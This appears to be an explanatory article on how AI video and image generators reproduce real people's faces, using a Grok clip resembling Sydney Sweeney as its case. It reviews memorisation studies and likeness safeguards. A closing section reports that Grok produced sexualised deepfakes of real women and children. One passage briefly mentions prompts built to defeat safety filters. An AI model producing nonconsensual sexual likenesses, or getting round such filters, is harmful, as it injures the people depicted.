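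In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used these comparisons to study which faces image generators have learned. They took the names and photographs of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia, from global stars to people few readers look up. They also invented a similar name for each person, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Two versions of the image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and two of a rival, Flux, then made four pictures for every name.

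The more often people viewed someone's Wikipedia page, the more the pictures tended to look like that person. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fame therefore accounted for only about 13% to 28% of the variation in resemblance (the square of the correlation). A model is more likely to be able to reproduce the face of a star than that of an obscure politician, but fame alone doesn't show that a particular model can reproduce a particular star's face. For the actress Casey Wilson, faces from both SDXL models scored above 0.37 for similarity to her photograph, while those from both Flux models scored below 0.07.

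### Detecting a memorised face without a photograph

Alper and colleagues also wanted a test that would work without a photograph of the person. They reasoned that a model that knows someone's face will draw roughly the same face each time, whereas a model that doesn't will invent a new one. Their *dispersion* score measures how much the faces vary:

δ = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Here k is the number of pictures, eᵢ is the embedding of picture i, and ē is the average embedding. The score is the average squared distance between each embedding and ē, so a low score means the faces are alike.

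With embeddings of length 1, the formula simplifies to δ = 1 − ‖ē‖². The term ‖ē‖² is the average of every embedding multiplied by every other, including itself. Four pictures give 16 such products. Four of them compare a face with itself and equal 1, and the other twelve have some average similarity s. So ‖ē‖² = (4 + 12s)/16, which gives:

δ = 0.75 × (1 − s)

The dispersion is 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.15 if the four faces have an average similarity of 0.8, and 0.60 if their average similarity is 0.2. The invented names averaged 0.58 on SDXL-Base, which corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.23, so the model drew a different person almost every time.

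A second score measures how similar the average face for one name is to the closest average face for any other name. A high value suggests that the model defaulted to a generic face. Alper and colleagues used both scores to predict how closely the pictures resembled the real person and to tell real names from invented ones.

| Model | Variation in resemblance explained by dispersion alone | Explained by both scores | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half |
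| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL-Base | 55% | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 29% | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Flux1-Dev | 22% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 14% | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 |

AUC, or "area under the curve," measures how well a test separates two groups. Here it is the probability that the test will rate a randomly chosen real name as more likely to be real than a randomly chosen invented one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The 0.95 for famous people on SDXL-Base means that the test, using both scores, would order about 19 in 20 pairs correctly.

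The results for Flux are weaker, especially for dispersion alone. Alper and colleagues suggest that Flux's pictures vary less to begin with. They cite 2026 research that attributes lost variety to *distillation*, which trains a model to produce pictures in fewer steps, and to tuning for attractive results. If a model draws nearly the same face for everybody, four similar faces are poor evidence that it has learned what a particular person looks like. Flux also seems able to depict fewer celebrities, and some users have speculated that its developers removed names from the captions.

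ArcFace's measure of resemblance is also imperfect, particularly for women. When people rated how closely SDXL-Base's pictures matched photographs of 100 celebrities, the correlation between their ratings and ArcFace's was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. Anyone using ArcFace to check the woman in the spaceship should therefore ask human viewers too.

### Prompts that describe people without naming them

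NAMESAKES tested prompts with names, but the published prompt for the January clip had none. An older paper, *Position* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is closer to that case. It introduced ImplicitBench, a set of tests using *implicit prompts*, which point to a person or thing without naming it. The set includes about 300 descriptions of celebrities from ten professions, written by the language model GPT-4. Six image generators made four pictures from each description, and ArcFace compared the faces with five pictures of the real person.

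| Model | Actors | Politicians | Singers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 71% | 61% | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57% | 76% | 36% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 64% | 78% | 72% |
| Midjourney | 80% | 72% | 54% |
| DALL-E 2 | 33% | 45% | 18% |
| DALL-E 3 | 42% | 51% | 18% |

The percentages show how often the models produced the intended celebrity. There were only about 30 people in each profession, so the gap between 64% and 71% for actors is roughly two people. The gap between Midjourney and the two DALL-E models is much larger, and Yang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the privacy rules of OpenAI, which makes DALL-E. As in NAMESAKES, the models did better with more famous people.

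These rates are high partly because the descriptions were so specific. The one for Natalie Portman mentions an Oscar, the film *Black Swan* and Israel, which together fit only her. Yang and colleagues also say they collected authentic photographs of each celebrity, but their examples include Mozart and the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai, who both died before photography existed. Either the matching used paintings for them, or they were left out of the results.

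Fraser's descriptions of Monroe cover only her appearance, and they worked much less often. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 111 pictures from phrases about her hair, lips, beauty mark and 1950s style. Fraser judged nine of them (8%) close to Monroe, apparently by eye. One unintended face also kept appearing, with some of the requested features but little likeness to Monroe.

Fraser also shows pictures of Monroe made by Grok. Those made with her name in the prompt look like archival photographs, while those made from only a description, including the white halter dress, look more like a stylised version of her. This is the only published evidence about Grok among these studies, but it is a few examples, all still pictures, with no success rate. Monroe is also an unusually easy case, because a few props are enough to suggest her. Fraser expects descriptions of contemporary people to produce only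 approximate matches.

A real face can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention a person. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, found that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" made Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce the face of a real clothing model. Online shops often paste hundreds of designs onto one photograph of someone in a plain shirt, so training data taken from their pages repeatedly pairs the same face with the words "unisex T-shirt." Yarkoni and colleagues tried 108 product phrases, and 43 produced at least one such repeated picture, mostly of objects such as rugs and phone cases.

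That mechanism needs a strong link between ordinary words and one picture. The camera and lighting instructions in Patrascu's prompt suit film stills, which mostly show actors, so those instructions may have made the model more likely to show an actor. This is a guess, and it would not explain why the model showed Sweeney in particular.

All this evidence comes from image generators, mostly older ones, but some of it probably applies to video. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note in *VideoMaker* (2024) that many researchers have built video models by extending image models, because good captioned video is scarce. Such a model can keep the faces the image model learned, as well as its ability to draw. A small number of papers study memorisation in video models, including two cited in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025). But NAMESAKES and ImplicitBench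 tested image models with names or descriptions, so neither shows what happened inside Grok.

### Explanations for the January clip

The simplest explanation is that Patrascu started from a picture of Sweeney, which the published text wouldn't reveal. Cloudflare's sample request for a later version has separate fields for the text and the picture, so someone could share the text without the picture. The technique works in other systems. Wu and colleagues added a single reference photograph to a video model's input as an extra frame without noise. The model could then use the photograph in generating every frame of the new video, which kept the person's appearance consistent.

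An uploaded picture would also fit PinkNews' judgement that the voice was wrong, since a photograph contains no sound. But the November clip also had the right face and the wrong voice, and its origin is just as unclear. The mismatch may only show that Grok was better at faces than at voices. The only evidence against an uploaded picture is First Curiosity's unsupported mention of the text-to-video option.

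Software may instead have rewritten the prompt before the video model received it, adding a description of an actress or even her name. *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Training-Free Prompt, Image, and Guidance Enhancement* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, keeps the user's words and inserts a clause about a person's age and facial features. Those details come from a photograph the user supplies, whereas a rewriter with only Patrascu's text would have had to make them up. Language models can also suggest a character without naming it. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) used GPT-4o to write such prompts for characters including Spider-Man and Batman.

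If a rewriter had added Sweeney's name to the prompt, the name would have had a strong effect. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *MagicNaming* that the part of SDXL's encoded prompt that holds a celebrity's name carries the person's identity almost independently of the rest. They could move that part into a prompt about something else and get the same person in a new scene. It's less clear why a rewriter would add a living actress's name to a scene about software, and xAI hasn't said whether Grok Imagine rewrote prompts in January.

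Another possibility is that Sweeney's face, or one close to it, was a default. If the prompt didn't describe the woman's looks, the model had to fill them in, and it may have used a face that was very common in its training data. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found something similar in Midjourney. They entered 130 prompts that the model was unlikely to recognise, such as invented names and misspelled words, and identified ten images that kept recurring. One showed a woman with a bird in place of a hat. They also found groups of near-identical images among 757,728 pictures made from other users' short prompts.

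Simonen and colleagues did not check whether any of these women were real. They also say that most users won't see default images, because familiar words in a long prompt pull the picture towards what they describe. Patrascu's prompt was detailed, but a long description of the camera and lighting can still leave out a character's face. Tuning a model to make attractive pictures could also narrow the range of faces it gives to young women in films, and Sweeney's face may be close to the middle of that range.

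Selection could have made an uncommon result look typical. Users often run a prompt many times and post only the best video. If each attempt has a probability p of showing a recognisable Sweeney, the chance of at least one in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 2%, a number invented here for illustration, the chance of at least one likeness in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With Fraser's 8% for Monroe, the chance would be 57% in ten attempts. None of the coverage reports how many videos Patrascu made before he chose this one.

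Musk then made a second selection. TechSpot reported that users were making more than a billion videos a month at the time. If one in a million showed a famous actress by accident, again an invented figure, that would have been over 1,000 videos a month. Musk saw only a tiny fraction of them, but he had posted about Sweeney several times and may have been more likely to notice a clip that looked like her. Selection shows that the model need not have produced Sweeney often, but it doesn't explain where the face came from.

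The resemblance may also be chance. A model generating a young blonde woman with regular features will sometimes produce one who looks like a well-known actress. Viewers who have just read that Musk posted a video of Sweeney will see the likeness more easily, and the journalists may have influenced one another. We Got This Covered also identified the man as Regé-Jean Page. If that was right, two accidental lookalikes in one clip would be a considerable coincidence, making an uploaded picture or a rewritten prompt more likely. But no other outlet identified him, so this could equally show how readily people see actors in generated faces.

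Finally, some commentators suspected deliberate tuning. Comic Sands wrote that the missing name led "many to wonder if Musk had altered Grok's responses again," and We Got This Covered suggested that Grok might be copying Musk's interest in Sweeney. Neither offered evidence. A video model would copy his interest only if xAI had trained it on his posts or added instructions based on them.

Such tuning would be technically easy. Fraser trained a small add-on for Stable Diffusion on the pictures the model had generated that looked most like Monroe, and the final version needed only 52 of them. With the add-on, even a request for a studio portrait of a woman tended to produce someone like Monroe. But a similar change to Grok would have put Sweeney into many unrelated videos, and none of the coverage reports users complaining that she kept appearing.

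An uploaded picture seems the most likely of these explanations, because it needs only a feature that Grok Imagine already offered. A learned face combined with selection is the next most likely, and deliberate tuning is the least likely. Chance and an automatic rewrite are harder to judge without more information.

### How repeated runs would separate them

The first step in investigating the clip is to read the whole prompt. If Patrascu's wording pointed to Sweeney without naming her, he wrote an implicit prompt, which would explain much of the likeness. If it didn't, the next step is to run the prompt many times on the January model, as text alone.

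| Explanation | Expected result of repeated runs | Useful further test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting picture | Sweeney almost never appears | Add a photograph of her and see whether the clip's look returns |
| Rewritten prompt | She appears whenever the added text points to her | Read the rewritten text or switch rewriting off |
| Default face | She appears in a large share of runs | Ask for women in unrelated scenes |
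| Selection | She appears in a small share of runs | Ask Patrascu how many videos he rejected |
| Chance | Faces vary, with an occasional loose resemblance | Compare the closest faces with other actresses |
| Deliberate tuning | She appears often, even in unrelated scenes | Compare earlier versions of Grok and inspect the training records |

If each video had a 2% chance of showing Sweeney's likeness, an investigator who made 50 videos would still have a 36% chance of never seeing it. With 150 videos, that chance falls to about 5%. If each were a ten-second clip, 150 videos would cost $105 at the developers' price of 70 cents per clip.

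The investigator would take a clear frame of the woman from each video and compare its embedding with those of several photographs of Sweeney and of other actresses of similar age and colouring. If the generated faces matched the other actresses equally well, the software would be detecting a type of face rather than Sweeney in particular. The investigator could also show the frames to people who hadn't heard about the clip and ask whether the woman reminded them of anyone.

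Dispersion can reveal a default face but miss an occasional one. If ten videos out of 100 showed Sweeney, only 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs of faces would both be hers, so the average would hardly change. The investigator would need to look for a small cluster of nearly identical faces. A tight cluster that matched her photographs would suggest memorisation, while scattered faces that only resembled her would fit chance better.

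It would be hard to tell a default face from deliberate tuning by running the prompt repeatedly, since both would produce Sweeney often. Running the same prompt on other companies' generators would help. If they also produced her, the most likely cause would be the large number of pictures of her online. If only Grok did, tuning would be more plausible, although a difference in training data could have the same effect.

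The test is harder to run now because xAI has replaced the January model. The picture generator version 1.5 apparently relies on may have learned different faces, and any filters xAI has added since January could also block Sweeney's likeness. A failure to reproduce her today would therefore be weak evidence about the original clip. None of the coverage mentions anyone rerunning the prompt at the time.

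Records of the original request would be better evidence than new runs of the prompt. Patrascu would know whether he uploaded a picture and how many attempts he made. If xAI kept the request, it could check whether it included a picture and whether the prompt was rewritten. With the same model, settings and starting noise, the company could probably reproduce the clip almost exactly. It could then change one part of the prompt at a time until Sweeney's face disappeared.

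## Ways to stop a generator using someone's likeness without consent

A developer can try to prevent unwanted likenesses at several stages, from choosing the training pictures to labelling the finished video. The clip Musk shared would be hard for some of these safeguards to catch, because the published prompt did not name Sweeney and it is unclear whether Patrascu uploaded a picture of her.

| Safeguard | What it takes in | What it decides | Could it have stopped the January clip? |
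| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | Pictures and captions | Which to remove or relabel | Removal might have, unless Patrascu uploaded a picture |
| Removing a learned identity | Activity inside the trained model | Which face to suppress | Possibly, but evidence on prompts without names is thin |
| Name filter | The text of the prompt | Whether to refuse it | No |
| Upload check | A picture from the user | Whether the user may animate that person | Only if he uploaded one of Sweeney |
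| Face matching | Frames from the finished video | Whether a face is too close to one on a protected list | Probably, if Sweeney was on the list |
| Registered consent | A person's recorded permission | Whether this user may depict them | Only if another check had recognised her |
| AI label | The finished video | How to mark it as AI-made | No |

### Changing the training data

The earliest safeguard is to leave a person's pictures out of the training data, as developers already do with pornography. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 used a classifier to filter unsafe pictures out of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. Unwanted material often survives filtering, and retraining a model from scratch to fix this is expensive.

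One person's face is harder to filter out of training data than nudity. Captions would identify only some pictures of Sweeney, because many film frames and group photographs aren't labeled with her name. The developer would need face recognition to find the others.

A gentler method is relabelling, in which the developer keeps the picture but replaces "Sydney Sweeney" in the caption with something like "a woman in a white gown." Some users suspect that the makers of Flux did this. Relabelling should weaken the link between her name and her face, but the model still trains on the face, now paired with ordinary words. This could make her slightly more likely to appear when a prompt asks for an unnamed woman. That is speculative, but it's a reason not to treat a model's failure to respond to a name as proof that the face is gone.

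Both approaches also miss many people, because anyone who becomes famous or objects after training has finished would have to wait for the next model.

### Removing a face from a trained model

Developers can also suppress a face that a model has already learned. Researchers call this *unlearning* or *concept erasure* and have mostly studied it in still images. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two text-to-video models, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo.

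They trained an extra network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to split the numbers inside the video model into separate features, each of which should ideally respond to one concept. They then looked for features that responded more strongly to one celebrity than to the background or to any other celebrity in the study. When the model makes a new video, their software uses these features to locate the celebrity in each frame and changes the model's prediction only there:

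new prediction = p − s × M × (p − n)

Here p is the model's noise prediction for the user's prompt, n is its prediction for a harmless replacement prompt, and s sets the strength of the change. M is 1 where the features indicate the celebrity and 0 elsewhere, so the background keeps p. If s is 1, the celebrity's part of the frame gets n.

The experiment covered Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift. Each had 400 prompts, half for training and half for testing. Wang and colleagues removed one person at a time and used Giphy's celebrity-recognition software to count how often that person still appeared. They also checked whether the other four remained recognisable.

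| Average recognition rate | CogVideoX | HunyuanVideo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target, before removal | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| Target, after removal | 8.0% | 19.2% |
| The other four, after removal | 58.6% | 61.5% |

The method worked well on CogVideoX, but on HunyuanVideo the software still recognised the target in almost one test in five. Recognition of the other celebrities fell by only about five percentage points on each model. This drop is measured from the first row to the last, which is a fair comparison because each person was left alone equally often.

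The extra computation could matter at Grok's scale. In the paper's tests on removing nudity, the method barely slowed CogVideoX but raised HunyuanVideo's time per frame from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds.

Recognition rates can also make a removal method look better than it is. *TEA* (2026), which tested the removal of up to ten celebrities from an image model, points out that the recognition software counts a picture with no face as "not recognised," so a method could score well by ruining pictures of people. *TEA* therefore also reports the share of pictures that still contain a face, which was at least 96.8% for its own method.

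Suppressing one face can also alter others, because a model uses many of the same components to generate all of them. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measured this with FID, a score for how far one set of pictures differs from another. When an older method removed Bruce Lee, pictures of Tom Cruise shifted by 13.11 and those of Marilyn Monroe by 6.68. The paper's method reduced these figures to 5.89 and 3.29.

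*UnHype* (2026) trained a single image model to remove 100 public figures while keeping 100 others. That is a large experiment, but a company that wanted to protect every working actor would need to remove far more people.

### Does removal work when the prompt omits the name?

*EraseSAE* doesn't report a celebrity test using prompts that named nobody. The method might still work on them, since it detects activity inside the model instead of words in the prompt. In the paper's nudity tests, it worked fairly well against prompts designed to defeat safeguards. On HunyuanVideo, these prompts produced nudity 22% to 31% of the time before removal and 4% to 7% afterwards. But nudity is a much broader concept than one woman's face, so this is only indirect evidence.

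Pham and colleagues point out that many removal methods train the model to forget a name, such as "Barack Obama," although people can describe Obama in many other ways. They trained with varied prompts that placed each person in everyday situations, and removed ten celebrities at once. An AI model rated how closely the new pictures resembled the celebrities. With a removal method called ACE, the average rating was 29.45% after training on names alone and 13.53% after training on varied prompts.

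A version of another method, UCE, hid the ten celebrities best, with a rating of 2.83%. But it scored only 24.40% for likeness to 15 celebrities it was supposed to preserve, compared with 75.05% for the improved version of ACE.

Pham and colleagues also removed a copyrighted cartoon character, then tried prompts that didn't name it. The character could still appear, and the varied training reduced this only modestly. If the same is true of faces, removing "Sydney Sweeney" from Grok would have made the January clip less likely but not impossible.

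An uploaded photograph requires a different defense because it supplies the face directly. *IREU* (2026) changes the part of a portrait generator that processes the user's picture, so that a protected person's photograph produces an invented face. *PIU* (2026) does something similar by retraining a few layers of Arc2Face, a generator that works from face embeddings instead of written prompts. Tools that accept both text and pictures, such as Grok Imagine, would probably need safeguards for both.

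Some research on "concept removal" isn't meant to protect likenesses. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) removes nudity and uses celebrities only to check for side effects. After the removal, Giphy's software recognised the right person in 90.7% of 2,750 generated pictures of 110 celebrities. Han and Li considered this a success because they wanted the model to keep drawing people normally. A developer could therefore use their method against nude pictures and still have a generator that makes recognisable likenesses of clothed actresses.

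### Checking names and uploaded pictures

A name filter checks a prompt against a list of names and refuses it if any match. It's easy to explain and takes little compute, but Patrascu's prompt contained nothing for it to match. It would also annoy people who share a celebrity's name.

If Grok added Sweeney's name when it rewrote the prompt, a filter could have caught the name only by checking the rewritten version. A language model could also check whether the prompt described a particular person. That would help with prompts that describe someone without naming them, but not if Patrascu wrote only about cameras, lighting and a woman in a spaceship.

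Company rules can reduce likenesses from implicit prompts without stopping them, as the ImplicitBench results for OpenAI's DALL-E models suggest.

An upload check examines a picture before the generator uses it. The strictest version refuses every photograph of a recognisable person. A more flexible version accepts photographs of the user, confirmed by a live selfie, and of other people who have given permission. Either version could have stopped the January clip, but only if it was made from a photograph of Sweeney rather than from text alone.

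X's restrictions that month were much narrower, covering only sexualised likenesses. On 14 January, two weeks before Musk's post, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that Grok would also refuse to generate such pictures from scratch, but only in places where they are illegal. The restrictions seem to have been incomplete even for sexualised images, since IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such material was still on the platform.

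### Comparing finished faces with a protected list

Face matching is the safeguard best suited to the January clip because it works regardless of how the face got into the video. After the model makes a video, the software turns the faces in several frames into embeddings and compares them with the embeddings of people on a protected list. If any similarity is above a threshold, the service blocks the video or sends it to a reviewer.

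A low threshold catches more likenesses but also blocks more innocent videos. In an invented example, a service checks a million videos with faces, and 1,000 of them show someone on its list without permission.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of likenesses missed | 5% | 30% |
| Share of innocent videos blocked | 1% | 0.01% |
| Likenesses caught | 950 | 700 |
| Likenesses missed | 50 | 300 |
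| Innocent videos blocked | 9,990 | About 100 |
| Blocked videos that really showed a listed person | 9% | 88% |

With the low threshold, the software wrongly blocks only 1% of innocent videos, but more than nine in ten blocked videos are innocent because innocent videos are so much more common than the ones it is meant to block. Raising the threshold nearly eliminates this problem but lets through 250 more likenesses.

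A longer list makes false alarms more common. If a face has a probability f of wrongly matching any one person, its chance of wrongly matching at least one of N people is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If f is one in a million, a list of 100 people gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and a list of 10,000 gives about 1%. The formula assumes independent comparisons, which isn't quite true. A woman who looks like one young blonde actress probably looks a bit like several others, so the false alarms would fall disproportionately on people like her.

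The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. Human review would be impractical at Grok's size. xAI's reported volume in February equals about 41.5 million videos a day, and if all of them contained faces, the low threshold would produce roughly 454,000 reviews daily. The service could instead generate the video again with a different face. Someone who asked for an unnamed woman in a spaceship has little reason to mind, and redoing the blocked videos would add only about 1% to the computation. A low threshold therefore looks practical for prompts that name nobody.

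The January clip would probably have failed such a check, since writers at five outlets saw Sweeney in it. But people and software don't always agree about faces. Alper and colleagues predicted resemblance less accurately for faces labelled as Black or as women, and they mention bias in face embeddings as one possible cause. A developer should measure missed matches and false alarms separately for different groups, because a threshold that works well on average may protect some people poorly.

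The list creates a privacy problem. To protect Sweeney, xAI would need embeddings of her face, either from photographs she supplied or from pictures it collected without asking. Many people who distrust the company would dislike both options. If the list leaked, it could also help others identify the people on it.

The service would also need an exception for real lookalikes. If an actress who resembles Sweeney wanted to make a video of herself, the service could ask her for a live selfie and allow the video if the generated woman looks more like her than like Sweeney.

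### Asking the person who appears

Under registered consent, a service doesn't allow users to depict a real person until that person has agreed. OpenAI used this approach in its Sora app, launched in September 2025. People who wanted to appear in videos recorded their face and voice, and OpenAI used the recording to verify them and to copy their appearance. They then chose who could use their likeness, and could withdraw permission later.

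The system at first failed to protect some people who had never registered. Users made videos imitating the actor Bryan Cranston, who took the matter to the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. In October 2025, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened protections for people who had not opted in.

Cranston's complaint shows why a consent register isn't enough by itself. The register only has pictures of people who have agreed to appear, so the service also needs a way to recognise people who haven't, such as a name filter or face matching. If Grok had had a register like Sora's in January, Sweeney's absence from it would have shown that she hadn't agreed, but another check would have had to recognise her first.

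Permission given to one company has little effect at others, so an actor who wants to control their likeness has to deal with each developer separately. OpenAI's register of permissions, for example, never covered Grok, and Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora in March 2026.

Synthesia, whose software makes videos with AI presenters, has an easier task than xAI. Its customers choose a presenter from a catalogue based on real actors, or create one of a person who has recorded their consent, so the software starts with a known face and known permissions. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) quotes a Synthesia clause that forbids customers from using the stock presenters in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. Grok Imagine invents most of its characters, so xAI can't rely on a catalogue and would have to check for accidental likenesses after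 generating them.

### Labelling the result

A label identifies a video as AI-made. It may be a visible mark or *provenance metadata*, which is information in the file about its origin. Labels help against deception, especially when a clip spreads without its original caption, but they don't address the lack of consent.

Even viewers would have gained little from a label in this case, because Musk had already said in his caption that the video came from Grok. A watermark would not have made Sweeney's face any less recognisable.

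### What xAI's rules required

In January 2026, xAI's rules on likenesses were short. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on 2 January 2025, was apparently still in force. The next version found dates to 11 May 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms. The company now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its current *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on 14 August, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) date from 27 October.

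| Subject | January 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy and publicity rights | Users may not violate them | The same, with examples such as showing someone in a false light |
| Sexual images | No pornographic likenesses | Also no undressing real people or placing them in intimate scenes |
| Deception | No misleading people about what an output is or where it came from | Also no deceptive impersonation or fabricated endorsements |
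| Labels | Users should disclose AI use where applicable | Users or the company may have to add a label, and users may not remove watermarks |
| Consent | No general requirement | Users guarantee that they have the consents the company needs to use a likeness |

xAI added the ban on undressing people at some point before 12 July 2026, when ConductAtlas first recorded it. The ban is absent from both the January policy and xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 10 April, so xAI seems to have restricted its software months before it wrote the rule into these documents.

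The January policy prohibited violating a person's "right to their publicity" only as an example of illegal activity, so whether Patrascu broke it with the Sweeney clip depends on the law. The policy also may not have applied to him. xAI's April terms exclude Grok on X, which has its own terms, and none of the coverage establishes whether he made the clip there or in the separate Grok app.

The current ban on fabricated endorsements comes closer to covering the complaint about promotion. But the woman in the clip mostly asks whether the news is true, and the caption makes it fairly clear that she is a demonstration of the tool. The caption also makes the ban on deceptive impersonation fit the clip less well.

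The guarantee about consent covers "User Content," which SpaceXSI defines to include the videos its software produces as well as the pictures and text that users provide. If Grok produced a video with Sweeney's face unprompted today, the user would be guaranteeing that SpaceXSI had the consents it needed to use her likeness, even if the user didn't recognise her. The terms also make users cover the company's costs from claims related to what they generate, to the extent the law allows.

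OpenAI's system for Sora let the person who would appear in a video decide whether to allow it. SpaceXSI instead relies on the user's word that the person consented, and its rules do not require anyone to contact that person. Someone who finds their face in a finished video can report it through Grok's menu or by email.

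## Grok's record with images of real people

Grok Imagine produced sexual videos of a real celebrity soon after its release. In August 2025, a journalist at the technology site The Verge asked it for pictures of the singer Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival, then animated one with a setting called "Spicy." In the resulting video, Swift's likeness tore off its clothes and danced topless. According to The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), this was the journalist's first try with the tool.

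The journalist had chosen a setting meant for suggestive videos, so the sexual tone was no accident, although the written request did not mention nudity. Hawkinson (2025) emphasised that omission in the headline, *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds*. The more serious failure was that xAI let users apply the setting to a recognisable real person, even though its own policy already banned pornographic likenesses.

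The journalist also tried other pictures of Swift. In some of the resulting videos she only swayed or gestured suggestively at her clothes, but in several she took most of her clothes off. xAI had clearly built in some restrictions. The tool returned blank squares when the journalist asked for nude still pictures, whether of Swift or of people in general. It also added only harmless movement to pictures of children, even with "Spicy" selected, but it had no comparable safeguard for videos of adult celebrities.

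One journalist's test can't show how often this happened, and some of the coverage exaggerated its results. eWeek wrote that the request produced dozens of suggestive pictures, but The Verge counted more than 30 pictures in all and described only several as revealing. Still, the journalist had used only an ordinary menu option and a $30 subscription. Musk said users had made over 34 million images with the tool since that Monday, so even a rare fault could have affected many people.

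Unlike the published prompt for the Sweeney clip, the request named the woman it depicted, so a simple name filter could have stopped it.

### Public requests to undress people

Journalists reported as early as May 2025 that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the practice became a craze in late December, after the launch of a feature for altering pictures and videos. Users replied to a photograph on X and asked Grok to change it, typically by putting a woman in a bikini or see-through clothing. Grok's account then posted the altered picture as a public reply.

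Posting the results in public made the abuse worse. A woman could find the picture under her own post, where her friends and colleagues could see it. Other users could see that the request had worked and make similar requests.

Most of the targets were women and girls, including Bollywood actors and ordinary users of X. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said that users had made sexualised pictures from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child. Some users asked for sexual poses, and others had Grok add blood and bruises.

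Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures. The same day, 35 US state attorneys general called on xAI to stop letting people make sexual deepfakes.

Indonesia was still blocking Grok when Musk shared the Sweeney clip on 28 January, and the European Commission had announced an investigation two days earlier.

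### How many pictures Grok made

Several organisations tried to measure the scandal in different ways in January. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, examined the apparent ages of people in Grok's pictures. Reuters counted requests over ten minutes. Bloomberg published an estimate of how many sexualised pictures Grok was making per hour. On 22 January, The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, released totals in the millions.

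| Source | Period | Material examined | What was counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 pictures | People who looked 18 or younger | 2%, including 30 pictures of young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Public requests to Grok | Attempts to put women in bikinis | 102 |
| Bloomberg | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Pictures Grok posted on X | Sexually suggestive or undressed pictures | About 6,700 an hour |
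| The New York Times | Nine days around New Year | About 4.4 million pictures | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 pictures, out of about 4.6 million | Sexualised pictures of anyone, including people in swimwear | About 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

The three largest estimates are closer when compared per hour. Bloomberg's is 6,700 pictures an hour, The New York Times' is about 8,300 and CCDH's is about 11,400. The Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious minimum, while CCDH also counted men and children. Bloomberg's figure covers a single day, which may have been quieter than others. CCDH has long criticized X, which sued it in 2023, but the Times' lower estimate is still close to two million pictures in total.

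Reuters' count can't be added to these figures or compared with them directly. It works out to about 600 requests an hour, but Grok might have refused some of them, and the journalists looked only for requests involving women and bikinis. Use was also growing quickly in the first week of January.

None of these figures measures how many pictures were made without consent, because a finished picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed, requested it herself, or exists at all. Dupré writes of "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images," which the measurements can't establish. The number of victims could still be very large, because many of the public requests plainly concerned photographs of other people.

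AI Forensics' 2% figure for children is about 400 pictures of people who looked 18 or younger, in any kind of clothing. Only 30 of its 20,000 pictures (0.15%) fell into its narrower category of young women and girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. CCDH's figure for children, 23,000, is about 0.5% of the pictures Grok made in the period CCDH studied. The two groups used different categories and their periods overlapped by only four days, so the difference between 0.15% and 0.5% doesn't show that the problem more than tripled.

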